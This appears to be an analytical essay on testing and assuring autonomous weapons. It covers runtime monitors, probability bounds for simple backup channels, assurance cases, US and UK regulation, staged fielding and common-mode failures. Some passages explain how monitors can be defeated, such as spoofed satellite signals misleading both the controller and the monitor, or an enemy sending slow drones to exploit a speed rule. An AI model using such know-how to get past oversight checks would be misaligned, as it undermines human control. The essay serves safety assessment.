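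The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) is designed first to do no harm, second to avoid interfering with the pilot, and only third to prevent crashes, according to the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*. It switches itself off if its sensors cannot be relied on. It acts only when a crash is imminent, because pilots would otherwise turn it off. Lyons, Ho and colleagues, who studied test pilots' trust in Auto GCAS, use the term "nuisance budget".

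Needless interventions are hard to avoid. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025) found that a NASA version for light aircraft prevented 98.5% of crashes across more than 60,000 simulated conditions. But when tested on recordings of more than 8,000 real flights, it would have intervened needlessly on over 30%, especially near airports.

Auto GCAS has two advantages that a weapon's monitor would often lack. It can rely on a stored map because the ground doesn't move, whereas a map of where civilians are can go out of date as they move. It also has a fallback, pulling up, that is nearly always safe for an aircraft about to crash. A weapon may have no equivalent, since a ship's gun that stops firing may let a missile through.

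### Trials on a test jet and a combat drone

The closest published test of an area limit on a combat aircraft used the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that can fly under experimental software. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 test scenarios over five flights, in which a human pilot tried to break limits on area, altitude and g-force. The Guardrails software kept the aircraft within the limits every time.

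As the aircraft approaches a limit, Guardrails gradually mixes the pilot's command with a safe manoeuvre, so the pilot keeps some control. This suits steering, but a decision to fire has no halfway point, so a monitor can only allow or block it.

AI has also flown the X-62A. SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'* describes Have Remy, a project in which AI software practised evading simulated missiles while pilots on board stood ready to take over.

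An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board to do this. In April 2026 a YFQ-42, a prototype combat drone, crashed because of a fault in its newly designed autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. Runtime assurance is meant to back up components such as a complex new autopilot, but a simpler autopilot can save an aircraft only if it takes over while there is still enough height and control to recover.

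None of these flights tested whether a monitor can stop a wrong attack. Research on driverless cars has a similar gap. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work focused more on avoiding collisions and staying on the road than on whether high-level commands were sensible. An autonomous weapon's worst mistakes are likely to be bad high-level decisions, such as flying accurately to the wrong target.

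### A simple channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby worked out how much a simple backup can reduce the probability of failure. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where a main protection system with about 100,000 lines of code works alongside a much simpler hard-wired one. Either can shut the reactor down.

The main channel fails on a given demand with probability pA. The simple channel may be perfect, meaning it will never fail dangerously. The probability that it is imperfect is pB.

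Both channels can fail on the same demand only if the main channel fails and the simple one contains a fault. Littlewood and Rushby make the worst-case assumption that a simple channel with a fault fails whenever the main one does. Whether the simple channel contains a fault does not change from one demand to the next, so knowing that it does does not help predict whether the main channel will fail on a particular demand. The chance that both channels fail on a demand is therefore at most pA × pB, where pA is the probability that the main channel fails on a demand and pB is the probability that the simple channel contains a fault.

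Suppose the munition's main software heads for a point outside the box on one flight in 100, and an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that the position monitor is imperfect. The probability of an attack outside the box is then at most 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

This is an average of two very different possibilities. There is a 95% chance that the monitor is perfect and no flight ever ends in such an attack, and a 5% chance that it is imperfect, in which case 1,000 flights could lead to about ten such attacks. Every munition carries the same monitor, so the army cannot spread this risk by buying more munitions.

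The assessor will also be unsure of both figures. Littlewood and Rushby cite a rule for combining them, which is to multiply the claims and add the doubts. After 300 clean flights, an assessor might be 95% confident that the main software fails on at most 1% of flights. If the assessor is also 90% confident that pB is at most 5%, the doubts add up to 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident in the limit of one flight in 2,000.

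In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood extend the result to systems that run continuously. If a ship's gun would fire outside its permitted sector once in 1,000 hours without a monitor, and the monitor on that sector has a 5% chance of being imperfect, the gun should fire outside the sector at most once in 20,000 hours on average.

Few engineers have experience of estimating pB. Littlewood and Rushby considered values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible, but acknowledged having little idea what assessors would choose in practice. As a reason for caution, Burns and Littlewood describe a supposedly proven method for checking that messages on a car's data network arrive on time. Researchers published it in 1994, and engineers used it on at least 20 million cars before someone found a flaw in 2007. The flaw does not seem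 to have made any messages late, so an imperfect check can still be harmless.

### Shared causes and ordinary backups

Both channels can fail together if they share a sensor or a mistaken requirement. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a probability C that a shared cause makes both fail, so the limit becomes C + (1 − C) × pA × pB. In their example, pA is one in 1,000, pB is one in 100 and C is one in 100,000. The limit is then about two in 100,000, and about half of it comes from C.

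C may be much larger for a weapon that faces an active enemy. If the munition's main controller and monitor use the same satellite receiver, and false signals mislead both on one flight in 500, the limit rises from one flight in 2,000 to about one in 400. Improving the monitor's code would then achieve very little, but giving the monitor a separate means of navigation would help much more.

Multiplying the two failure rates would be wrong if the backup were another complex program, because the same inputs can be hard for both. Suppose one flight in ten is hazy, and each of two target recognisers is wrong on 10% of hazy flights and never on clear ones. Each is then wrong on 1% of all flights, and multiplying those rates gives one flight in 10,000 on which both are wrong. If their mistakes on hazy flights are independent of each other, both are in fact wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of flights,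 or one in 1,000, which is ten times as often. Knight and Leveson found the same kind of dependence in an experiment with real programs.

A perfect channel handles hard cases, such as haze, as well as easy ones, so the multiplication depends on perfection, not just high reliability. A second recogniser can still be worth having, but nobody can claim that it may be perfect, so testers have to measure how often both recognisers are wrong at once.

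### Capping the harm from each failure

A limit can cap the harm a weapon does even if its software fails every time. Suppose a drone carries eight small missiles, and a fault makes it mistake every bus for an armoured vehicle. If a counter allows only one missile until a person reviews the result, the drone can hit at most one bus before the review instead of eight.

A monitor can enforce several limits of this kind with a simple comparison.

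| Limit | What the monitor compares | What it caps | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Predicted impact point with the permitted box | The people and objects within reach | An attack on anything in the box |
| Time | Clock with the expiry time | How outdated the commander's information can become | An attack on someone who has just arrived |
| Number of shots | Counter with the maximum | Wrong attacks by each weapon | The first wrong attack |
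| Target type | Measured radio frequency with a permitted list | The kinds of transmitter it can attack | An attack on a civilian radar with a similar frequency |

These limits work best together. An area limit protects civilians only if the commander knows that none are in the area, and that knowledge becomes less reliable over time, so the area limit needs a time limit. The area limit also has to allow for the warhead's lethal radius and for position error. If fragments can kill at 100 metres and the position may be wrong by 20 metres, the predicted impact point should stay at least 120 metres inside the boundary of any area that is free of civilians.

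A limit on each weapon does not cap the harm from a group. Ten drones with the same fault and one permitted shot each could hit ten buses. A shared counter could stop the rest after the first shot, but it needs a radio link that the enemy may jam. Launching one or two drones and checking the results before sending more avoids this problem, but it warns the enemy.

Tighter limits make the weapon less useful. A mobile launcher can escape by driving 200 metres out of the box, and the commander may respond by drawing a larger box next time. The monitor will enforce the larger box just as reliably, but the limit on harm will be weaker.

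### What a simple monitor cannot identify

The frequency check uses the raw signal and ignores the label, so it would catch the labelling fault if the harbour radar used a frequency that was not on the list. But a permitted frequency does not show that the transmitter is military, and an enemy could put its radar beside a hospital.

Most questions about identity, such as whether the people in a truck are soldiers, can only be answered by another recogniser or a person, and either can be wrong about the same difficult cases as the main system. Littlewood and Rushby similarly argue that a monitor may perfectly detect the condition its designers chose, but that condition never perfectly matches the real danger.

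One example is American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled in May 1997. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor, working as its designers had specified, triggered a reset, and the pilots' main instruments went blank while they were trying to recover.

A ship's gun could have the same problem. A rule against firing at anything slower than 200 metres a second would protect an airliner coming in to land, but it would also protect a slow attack drone, and an enemy who learned of the rule would send slow drones. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that where needless interventions are very harmful, the probability that the monitor is imperfect in this respect may have to be as low as one in a million, unless tests show that even an imperfect monitor would rarely intervene needlessly.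 Monitors that block attacks are therefore easier to justify on weapons that search for targets than on weapons that defend people against incoming missiles.

### A person as the monitor

Many armed forces rely on an operator to stop wrong attacks. People can judge things that no simple rule covers, such as whether a crowd around a vehicle looks like a funeral. An operator can be assessed like any other monitor, by the share of wrong attacks he or she would stop in time.

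Operators often have too little time to intervene. If a ship's radar detects an object six kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second, and the gun has to open fire at two kilometres, the crew has about 13 seconds. An officer who needs five seconds to notice the alert and ten to understand it will decide too late. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a similar requirement for test pilots, who must be warned early enough to abort the manoeuvre. The operator also needs a way to intervene that works. The instructor over Arizona had none, despite seeing the danger and giving the right order, because the only person who could carry it out was unconscious.

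Workload reduces the operator's value further. Suppose one officer supervises ten munitions, each of which proposes an attack every ten minutes on average. An attack goes ahead unless the officer vetoes it within 30 seconds, and examining the picture takes all of that time. If the proposals come at random moments, about a third will arrive while the officer is busy with another one and will go ahead unexamined. With 20 munitions, the share rises to about half.

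Requiring an officer to approve each attack prevents a munition from striking when it receives no answer, because it keeps circling instead. Some targets will escape while the munition waits, and the officer will feel pressure to approve attacks faster. A weapon that has to work under jamming may not be able to request approval at all.

Operators may also trust the machine too much. If 99 of every 100 proposals are correct, an officer who approves everything is right 99% of the time and gets little practice at spotting mistakes. The Army had trained its Patriot crews to trust the software, and they accepted its wrong classification of a friendly aircraft.

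Even an attentive officer's errors are not independent of the recogniser's if both depend on the same camera. Suppose the officer misses 10% of wrong targets in clear pictures but 60% in blurred ones, and the recogniser makes mistakes only in blurred ones. If the recogniser proposes a wrong target on 1% of flights, then 0.01 × 0.6, or 0.6%, of flights end in a wrong attack, instead of the 0.1% expected from the officer's miss rate in clear pictures. A second source of information, such as another drone's camera or a list of protected sites, could help the officer more than a longer look at the same picture.

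An army can measure what share of the weapon's wrong proposals its operators stop by inserting some into ordinary exercises. The result will probably be too high, because an operator who meets a wrong proposal every hour in training is likely to be more alert than one who has seen only correct ones for a month.

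## Assurance cases and the decision to field a weapon

An official must either approve or reject a weapon, but each kind of evidence covers only part of what the official needs to know. A proof may cover the weapon's position check, while trial flights test its target recogniser and exercises test its operators. An assurance case combines this evidence into one argument.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of an assurance case. Claims state what has to be true of the weapon, evidence is what testers have observed, and the argument explains why results from the test range support a claim about the weapon in service. The paper's main concern is the argument, because an organisation can compile claims and test results without anyone asking whether the results apply in the field.

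### A case for one munition

Suppose an army retrains its loitering munition to attack armoured vehicles. The commander marks an area of open farmland and launches in daylight, and the munition has 40 minutes to make one attack. The top claim is that at most 2.1% of flights end in an attack on anything other than an armoured vehicle inside the area the commander meant to mark. The table divides this claim into three sub-claims, with invented figures.

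| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main assumption | Doubt from limited testing | Doubt about the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The munition strikes outside the marked area on at most 0.1% of flights | A proof of the position check, and 3,000 navigation runs without a dangerous error | The enemy's jamming and false signals resemble those in the tests | 5% | 3% |
| Inside the area, it strikes something other than an armoured vehicle on at most 1% of flights | 300 flights over buses, tractors and trucks without a wrong attack | The vehicles and weather in the trials match those in use | 5% | 10% |
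| Crews mark the wrong area or launch in untested conditions on at most 1% of flights | 300 planning exercises without such a mistake | Tired crews in combat do as well as crews in exercises | 5% | 7% |

The limits in the sub-claims add up to 2.1%. The 5% doubts are calculated from clean tests, while the doubts about the assumptions are an assessor's judgement. All six doubts add up to 35%, so the army can be at least 65% confident in the top claim.

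Since 20 of those 35 percentage points come from the assumptions, repeating the same tests would never raise the confidence above 80%. A survey of the vehicles that farmers in the region drive might strengthen the case more than another hundred flights.

Writing the case down also shows which targets the top claim fails to exclude. An armoured ambulance, a tank whose crew is surrendering and a friendly vehicle that has strayed into the area are all armoured vehicles, so the munition could strike any of them and the claim would still be true. The commander has to rule them out before each launch, using reconnaissance that goes out of date while the munition circles. The case should state this check as a condition of use.

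### How much doubt a decision can carry

People easily forget their doubts about a test's assumptions once it has produced a number. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, describe a system that handles 4,602 demands without a failure. This supports 99% confidence that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, provided that the testers would have noticed any failure and that the demands were typical of real use. Suppose an assessor is only 95% sure that both conditions hold, and would disregard the tests otherwise. The confidence falls to 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%, and no number of further demands could raise it above 95%.

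An official must still decide how to handle the remaining doubt. One informal approach is to collect evidence for a very strong claim, then rely on a much weaker one as if it were certain. For example, someone who is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands might plan for one failure in 1,000 demands and feel safe doing so.

Bishop and colleagues worked out when this is justified. Let y be the claimed limit on the failure probability and x the probability that the claim is false. The most pessimistic belief consistent with these two numbers is that the system fails with probability y if the claim is true, and on every demand if it is false. The chance of failure on the next demand is then y(1 − x) + x. With y at one in 100,000 and x at 1%, this is about one in 100, ten times the one in 1,000 that the official planned on. To justify one in 1,000 from the same claim,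 the assessor would have to be about 99.9% confident in it.

Few assessors believe that a doubtful system would fail every time, and Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their method can be very conservative. Operation without failures lowers the worst-case figure, because a system that always failed would have failed its first test. But the formula shows where effort is wasted. If the munition's developers tightened the top claim from 2.1% to 0.2% and left the doubt at 35%, the worst-case figure would hardly change.

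Regulators have sometimes accepted a failure probability without recording how confident anyone was in it. Bishop and colleagues report that, for the protection software at Sizewell B, it was never clear how confident the assessors were in the accepted figure of one failure in 1,000 demands, or how confident the regulator needed to be. A later study group discussed a principle that assessors should be "as confident as reasonably practicable", but nobody had formally adopted it when Bishop and colleagues wrote.

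### The risk of confirmation bias

The people who write an assurance case usually want the weapon approved. Nancy Leveson, who ran the multi-version programming experiment with John Knight, has argued that asking engineers to show that a system is safe encourages them to collect evidence for what they already believe.

The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They treated the case largely as paperwork and missed the design flaws behind the fire.

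Leveson's remedy is to have analysts try to show how the system could be unsafe instead. Other engineers keep the assurance case but require its writers to list "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false, and either answer each one or mark it as unresolved. A defeater for the munition might be that a combine harvester with its unloading pipe extended looks like a tank with a gun when seen from above. If the 300 clean flights took place in spring, they do not rule this out, and the munition still needs to be flown over a harvest.

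Independent reviewers can also look for such gaps. Bishop and colleagues quote British nuclear safety principles under which a team independent of the supplier checks the finished software, and others independently assess the test programme. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that their authors would focus on what could go wrong.

These remedies are weakest against faults that nobody suspects, because someone has to think of a defeater before anyone can investigate it. But dropping assurance cases would not remove the bias. An official who approves a weapon without a written argument has the same hopes for it, and reviewers then have no specific argument to challenge.

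### Licensing a machine like a driver

Several proposals adapt these ideas to military autonomy. *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* (Tate, 2019) describes a scheme from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon. A certifying authority would license a system only for the conditions that testing had covered, much as a car licence does not allow someone to drive a heavy truck. Some licences would cover only a particular combination of machine and crew.

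Before granting the licence, the authority would examine how the system decides as well as what it does. A vehicle that hits a tree may have failed to see it, failed to recognise it, planned a bad path around it, treated it as something it could drive through, or hit it to avoid something worse. Testers need instruments that distinguish these causes. Similarly, a munition could pass 300 trials by recognising either the shape of a tank or the churned mud around the tanks on the test range. The hit record would be the same either way, but a munition that relied on the mud would fail on a paved road.

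Tate argues that authorities could trust a system in untested situations if it consistently acted for the right reasons. Checking those reasons is practical for a route planner that records the options it compared and why it rejected some of them. A neural network keeps no such record, and researchers have only imperfect methods for finding what its outputs depend on. The authority may therefore be unable to examine the component that most needs examination.

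Spayne, Lacey and colleagues draw a similar idea from British practice in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?* In the Royal Navy, one set of authorities certifies that equipment is "safe to operate", and another ensures that crews "operate safely", much as a car needs a roadworthiness certificate and its driver needs a licence. A weapon that selects its own targets does part of the crew's job, and neither set of authorities has the expertise to check its training data. The paper proposes a third approval, "safe to operate itself safely".

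Spayne and colleagues' process includes an early check on whether the task needs autonomy at all, and the navy can stop the project at that point. A system that continues receives only interim accreditation for a specific environment. It earns full accreditation through consistently safe performance in service, and the navy can withdraw the approval at any time. Spayne and colleagues expect that some systems will never qualify, and they consider it unviable for now to buy autonomous systems as the rule rather than the exception.

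The model is hypothetical and was being checked through interviews rather than on a real weapon. It also needs a definition of consistent performance, since 30 launches without a failure would not rule out a failure rate of almost 10%.

Richard and colleagues deal with a different kind of system, AI agents that pursue goals, use software tools and remember earlier work. These agents help commanders rather than guide warheads. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which such agents scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. Such an agent might one day suggest the area that the munition's commander marks.

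Richard and colleagues used 240 documented test practices to identify eight assumptions that testers make, including that the system behaves repeatably and that old results stay valid. AI agents weaken all eight. For instance, an agent that stores what it learns may behave differently next week even if nobody has updated it. Richard and colleagues conclude that the evidence cannot support broad claims about AI agents, but that better methods could support narrow ones, such as the claim that an agent stays within a defined mission.

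Where no evidence is available, they suggest making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty and setting conditions under which the approval expires. For the munition, the head of the test range might be responsible for the doubt about farm vehicles, and the approval would expire when the harvest begins. The electronic-warfare staff might be responsible for the doubt about false signals, and the approval would expire after 90 days or as soon as a new enemy jammer appears. If those responsible had no new evidence by then, the army would stop using the munition in those conditions. This prevents a temporary judgement from becoming permanent simply because everyone has forgotten it, although it does not reduce the uncertainty.

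### What the rules require

The 2023 US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (3000.09) requires realistic tests of American autonomous weapons, including tests against an enemy who adapts. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected and completes its attacks within the area and time the commander intended. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must break off the attack or request input from an operator. The directive does not express sufficient confidence as a percentage.

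Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. Prototypes count as fielded once troops use them in operations, so the military cannot avoid the fielding review by calling a weapon experimental.

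The main exemption from senior review covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as missiles. The Phalanx gun qualifies, and the Patriot probably does too. The exemption is understandable because a crew under missile attack needs to respond quickly, but Patriots made some of the best-documented mistaken attacks. Exempt weapons still have to go through the tests.

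The munition for attacking armoured vehicles would need both approvals. A later decision to have it attack trucks or fly over towns would require a new review if the change was substantial and fell outside what the officials had approved. A new review would therefore be needed much sooner if the original approval was for "armoured vehicles on open farmland in daylight" than if it was for "ground vehicles".

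After the initial operational tests, developers must test each further change to make sure it has not weakened critical safety features. If a change affects how the weapon moves between states such as searching and attacking, the whole system may need new operational tests. The armed service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that require more testing.

Before fielding, the reviewing officials must also verify that developers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered in service. The directive thus allows for faults that testing missed. But developers who can reprogram a weapon in a day may still need weeks to test the new version.

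The directive sets no numerical limit on unintended engagements. It calls for reducing them to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, and assigns the under secretary for research to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, though the waiver clause does not mention the testing requirements.

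The department's 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems gives advice on methods but sets no pass mark, so it does not fill this gap. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) notes that such guidance, unlike policy, is generally optional.

The British Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), covers military AI throughout its life and likewise leaves the acceptable level of risk to judgement. Spayne and colleagues explain that the British forces assign such judgements to officers called duty holders, who must keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable". The graver the risk to life, the more senior the officer who has to accept it. This makes someone answerable for the decision, but two officers could accept very different failure rates for the same weapon.

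The Pentagon does not appear to have replaced Directive 3000.09, although its wider policy is changing. According to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 foresees AI starting actions while people monitor it. The doctrine also says that the speed of future warfare may require fully autonomous systems. It covers how commanders choose targets and does not cancel the directive's tests or reviews.

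### Fewer testers and faster weapons

The directive gives an important role to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The office approves test plans for the largest programmes, sets standards for data collected after fielding and decides how much retesting a modified weapon needs.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Hegseth expected the changes to save $300 million a year. Tables in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) show that the office had recovered to 45 posts by January 2026. They also show that the number of weapon programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some programmes left the list because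 they had finished testing or been cancelled. Even so, the office went from about two programmes per post to almost four.

Staff told GAO that they had taken on programmes outside their expertise, which made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented weaknesses. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps in expertise, and autonomous weapons are particularly exposed to jamming and false signals. GAO did not identify a fielded weapon with a fault that the office had missed because of the cuts, though such a case might take years to appear.

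In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on the "middle tier" route, which skips some of the usual steps to field weapons sooner. Staff feared that the armed services could use this route to avoid tests that the law requires. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing whichever route a weapon takes, but if the office does not oversee a programme, there may be nobody outside the service to check how realistic the tests were.

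GAO also surveyed ten military AI projects in the summer of 2025, including some that recognise targets automatically, and published the results in October 2026. Three of the ten officials who answered did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Some of the projects were at an early stage. GAO warned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, 2026). The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026 (GAO, *Artificial Intelligence*).

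Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI. By April 2026, 29 of that plan's 64 tasks were unfinished, and the division in charge had filled three of its ten posts (Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026)). The department agreed to address the staffing, but its officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

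Hegseth justifies speed by arguing that people also die when a weapon arrives late. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. GAO found in June 2025 that 79 major weapon programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, compared with 10 years for a similar group in 2019.

The argument for fielding a weapon sooner is strongest for defensive weapons. Suppose drones kill two soldiers a month at a base, and a new gun would stop them. Twelve soldiers would die during six more months of testing. If those tests had a 20% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill ten people, they would save two lives on average, so the army should field the gun now. The argument is weaker for a weapon that attacks armoured vehicles if the army can already do this with artillery or piloted drones. Delay then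 does less harm, and the people most at risk from a hasty decision are the farmers in the marked area, who gain nothing from the weapon.

Hegseth applied this reasoning to counter-drone weapons in September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the memo tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and allows interim approvals where tests indicate low or manageable risk. The memo assigns an owner and a deadline to every approval hurdle, whereas Richard and colleagues would assign them to every remaining uncertainty. An armed force could do both, and an interim approval would be a natural place to list the remaining uncertainties.

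The memo also requires approvers to reuse another service's test results for commanders who face the same threat. This avoids repeated work, but two bases that face the same drones can have very different surroundings.

Cutting tests may not speed up deliveries much either. According to GAO, programmes begin with unrealistic plans, and tests reveal the problems late. GAO recommended involving testers from the start, testing in repeated cycles and getting regular user feedback. The department's policies for its major weapons mostly did not require these practices. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly accepted five.

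### Releasing a weapon in stages

An army can field a weapon somewhat sooner without taking the whole risk at once if it does so in stages, with a check between them. It can base the size of the next stage on the number of test engagements completed without a wrong attack. After n such engagements, the upper bound on the rate of wrong attacks is about 3/n, so a next stage of n/3 launches should produce no more than about one wrong attack on average, even if the true rate is as high as the bound.

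After 300 clean trial flights, the first stage would therefore be 100 launches. If all of them were clean, the total would be 400 and the next stage could have 133. Five clean stages would add up to about 960 launches. If the army instead made 960 launches at once based on the trials alone, it would, by the same reasoning, have to allow for nearly ten wrong attacks.

The pauses between stages are essential, because an army could use up 100 munitions in an afternoon. Before the next stage, somebody has to establish what each munition hit, using video from the munition or from a second drone. Launches with unknown results cannot count as free of wrong attacks. After one wrong attack, every unit should stop using the munition until engineers have explained the error, since every copy contains the same fault.

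The army can also relax human control in stages. An operator might approve each attack at first, later have only a veto, and finally let the munition act alone. A good record with an operator approving attacks is poor evidence that the munition will perform well alone, because the operator may have stopped its mistakes. The army should log every target the munition proposes and count wrong proposals as failures even if the operator rejected them. It could also run the recogniser on unarmed reconnaissance drones to collect such records without endangering anyone.

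An army may not have time to field a weapon in stages during a war. If an invasion begins, a commander will probably use every munition in the first week. An army that expects this has to complete the early stages in exercises, where it can't observe real enemy tactics.

Monitoring has to continue after the last stage, because conditions can drift away from those in the assurance case. Suppose the case puts the share of flights passing near villages at 10%, but 14 of the last 60 logged flights did so. If the true share were still 10%, a count that high would occur only about once in 500 such samples. No munition has yet hit anything it should not have, but the 10% assumption is almost certainly false. The army should either keep the munitions away from villages or test them there before it continues.

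## What remaining faults imply for the use of autonomous weapons

An army that doesn't use its munitions near villages until it has tested them for that setting accepts that they may contain faults, and manages the risk by restricting their use. Many campaigners and some governments want firmer measures. Their argument from residual faults has three premises: complex software keeps some faults after testing, tests can put an upper limit on the chance of failure but cannot bring that limit to zero, and a weapon that fails can kill people nobody meant to attack.

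There is strong evidence that faults survive in any program as complicated as a target recogniser, though one as small as the munition's position check may have none. The other premises are hard to dispute. But together the premises show only that an autonomous weapon has some chance of killing the wrong people, and societies accept many machines that can kill people by mistake. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses, largely because of software faults. Hospitals still use computer-controlled radiotherapy because it helps far more patients than it harms.

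Each practical conclusion therefore needs a further premise.

| Conclusion | Further premise | Evidence against that premise |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all autonomous weapons | No limits on use can make the risk acceptable | A long, well-recorded history of safe use within limits |
| Ban only unpredictable ones | Reviewers can tell which weapons are too unpredictable | Reviewers who disagree about the same test results |
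| Restrict where and how forces use them | The limits hold even when the software fails | Wrong attacks inside the limits, or commanders who loosen them |
| Require a person to approve each attack | People stop enough wrong attacks in time | Exercises in which operators approve most wrong proposals |

Some people support a ban on autonomous weapons because they think no machine should decide who dies. That objection would apply equally to a weapon without faults, so evidence about faults cannot settle it.

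### One fault in a thousand weapons

Suppose an army launches 1,000 munitions in one operation, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of attacking the wrong target. If the failures are independent, such an operation would produce one wrong attack on average, with a 37% chance of none and about a one-in-nine-million chance of ten or more.

Now suppose the only cause is a fault that all the munitions share, and that a single event, such as a particular date, triggers it in all of them. If that event has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening during the operation, the average is still one wrong attack, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which the army sends 100 batches of ten and each batch meets its own conditions, so a trigger affects either a whole batch or none of it.

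| | Independent failures | Batches of ten | One trigger for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no wrong attack | 37% | 90% | 99.9% |
| Chance of ten or more | 1 in 9 million | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| Most wrong attacks from one trigger | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |

Munitions with the same fault fail at the same time only if they encounter the condition that triggers it at the same time. An army that launches them in batches over time and checks the results of each batch can therefore stop after the first one that fails.

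If ten wrong attacks were ten times as bad as one, all three cases would be equally bad on average. The shared trigger is worse only if a large cluster of wrong attacks does more harm than the same number of isolated ones, which seems likely. A government might accept an apology for one stray strike on a border post, but it would probably treat a thousand strikes in an hour as an invasion.

A good record is also less informative about shared triggers. Fifty operations of 1,000 attacks each without a wrong attack provide only 50 tests of whether a trigger occurs during an operation, despite the 50,000 clean attacks. The 95% upper bound on the chance of a mass failure is therefore still about 6% per operation.

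Autonomous munitions share software, as driverless cars do, but driverless cars rarely face an enemy who wants them to fail. An enemy who captures one munition can look for faults that all of them share, then deliberately create the conditions that trigger those faults. The ICRC argues that hacking, deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. There may also be no time to respond to a fault. Waymo had time to take its cars off freeways after a series of incidents, but if 1,000 munitions attack within ten minutes and it takes an hour to establish what the first one hit, it will be too late to stop the rest.

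### How much harm before someone can intervene

Scharre bases his case on this delay. He sets legal questions aside, assumes that the weapon works properly in most conditions, and asks how much damage it could do before a person corrected it. This damage potential, as he calls it, depends on the warhead, the type of target, the speed of attacks, the ammunition on board, the range and the time until someone can intervene.

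He compares four weapons whose seekers all mistake civilian or friendly radars for enemy ones. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely radar, so it will hit a wrong one only if that radar is in its narrow field of view. The Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to find a wrong radar, but it can hit only one. A hypothetical drone that asks for approval before each shot might fire one missile at a wrong radar, but its operator could then stop it. The same drone without the approval step could keep firing until it ran out of missiles.

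A country might send an armed drone to patrol during a crisis, and a fault could then start the fighting. The Harpy does not pose this danger, because launching one is already a decision to use force.

Scharre adds that copies of a program can all make the same mistake at once, which thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do. Human crews share training, displays and orders, so their mistakes are less varied than this comparison suggests, but it is still hard to imagine a thousand crews all firing at the wrong target within the same ten minutes.

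Scharre concludes that autonomous weapons carry a qualitatively different risk from similar weapons that need human approval for each attack. This comparison assumes that the weapons are otherwise equal, which is often not the case. An autonomous munition with one small warhead, confined to a small area for ten minutes, may have less damage potential than a large bomb that a person has aimed at the wrong coordinates. Scharre gives no failure rates and does not call for a ban. His argument supports capping the damage potential of each weapon and of all the weapons in use at once, and keeping human approval wherever there is time for it.

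### Are accidents inevitable?

Scharre's view that failures are inevitable comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that accidents are bound to happen when a system's parts interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee and are tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can react.

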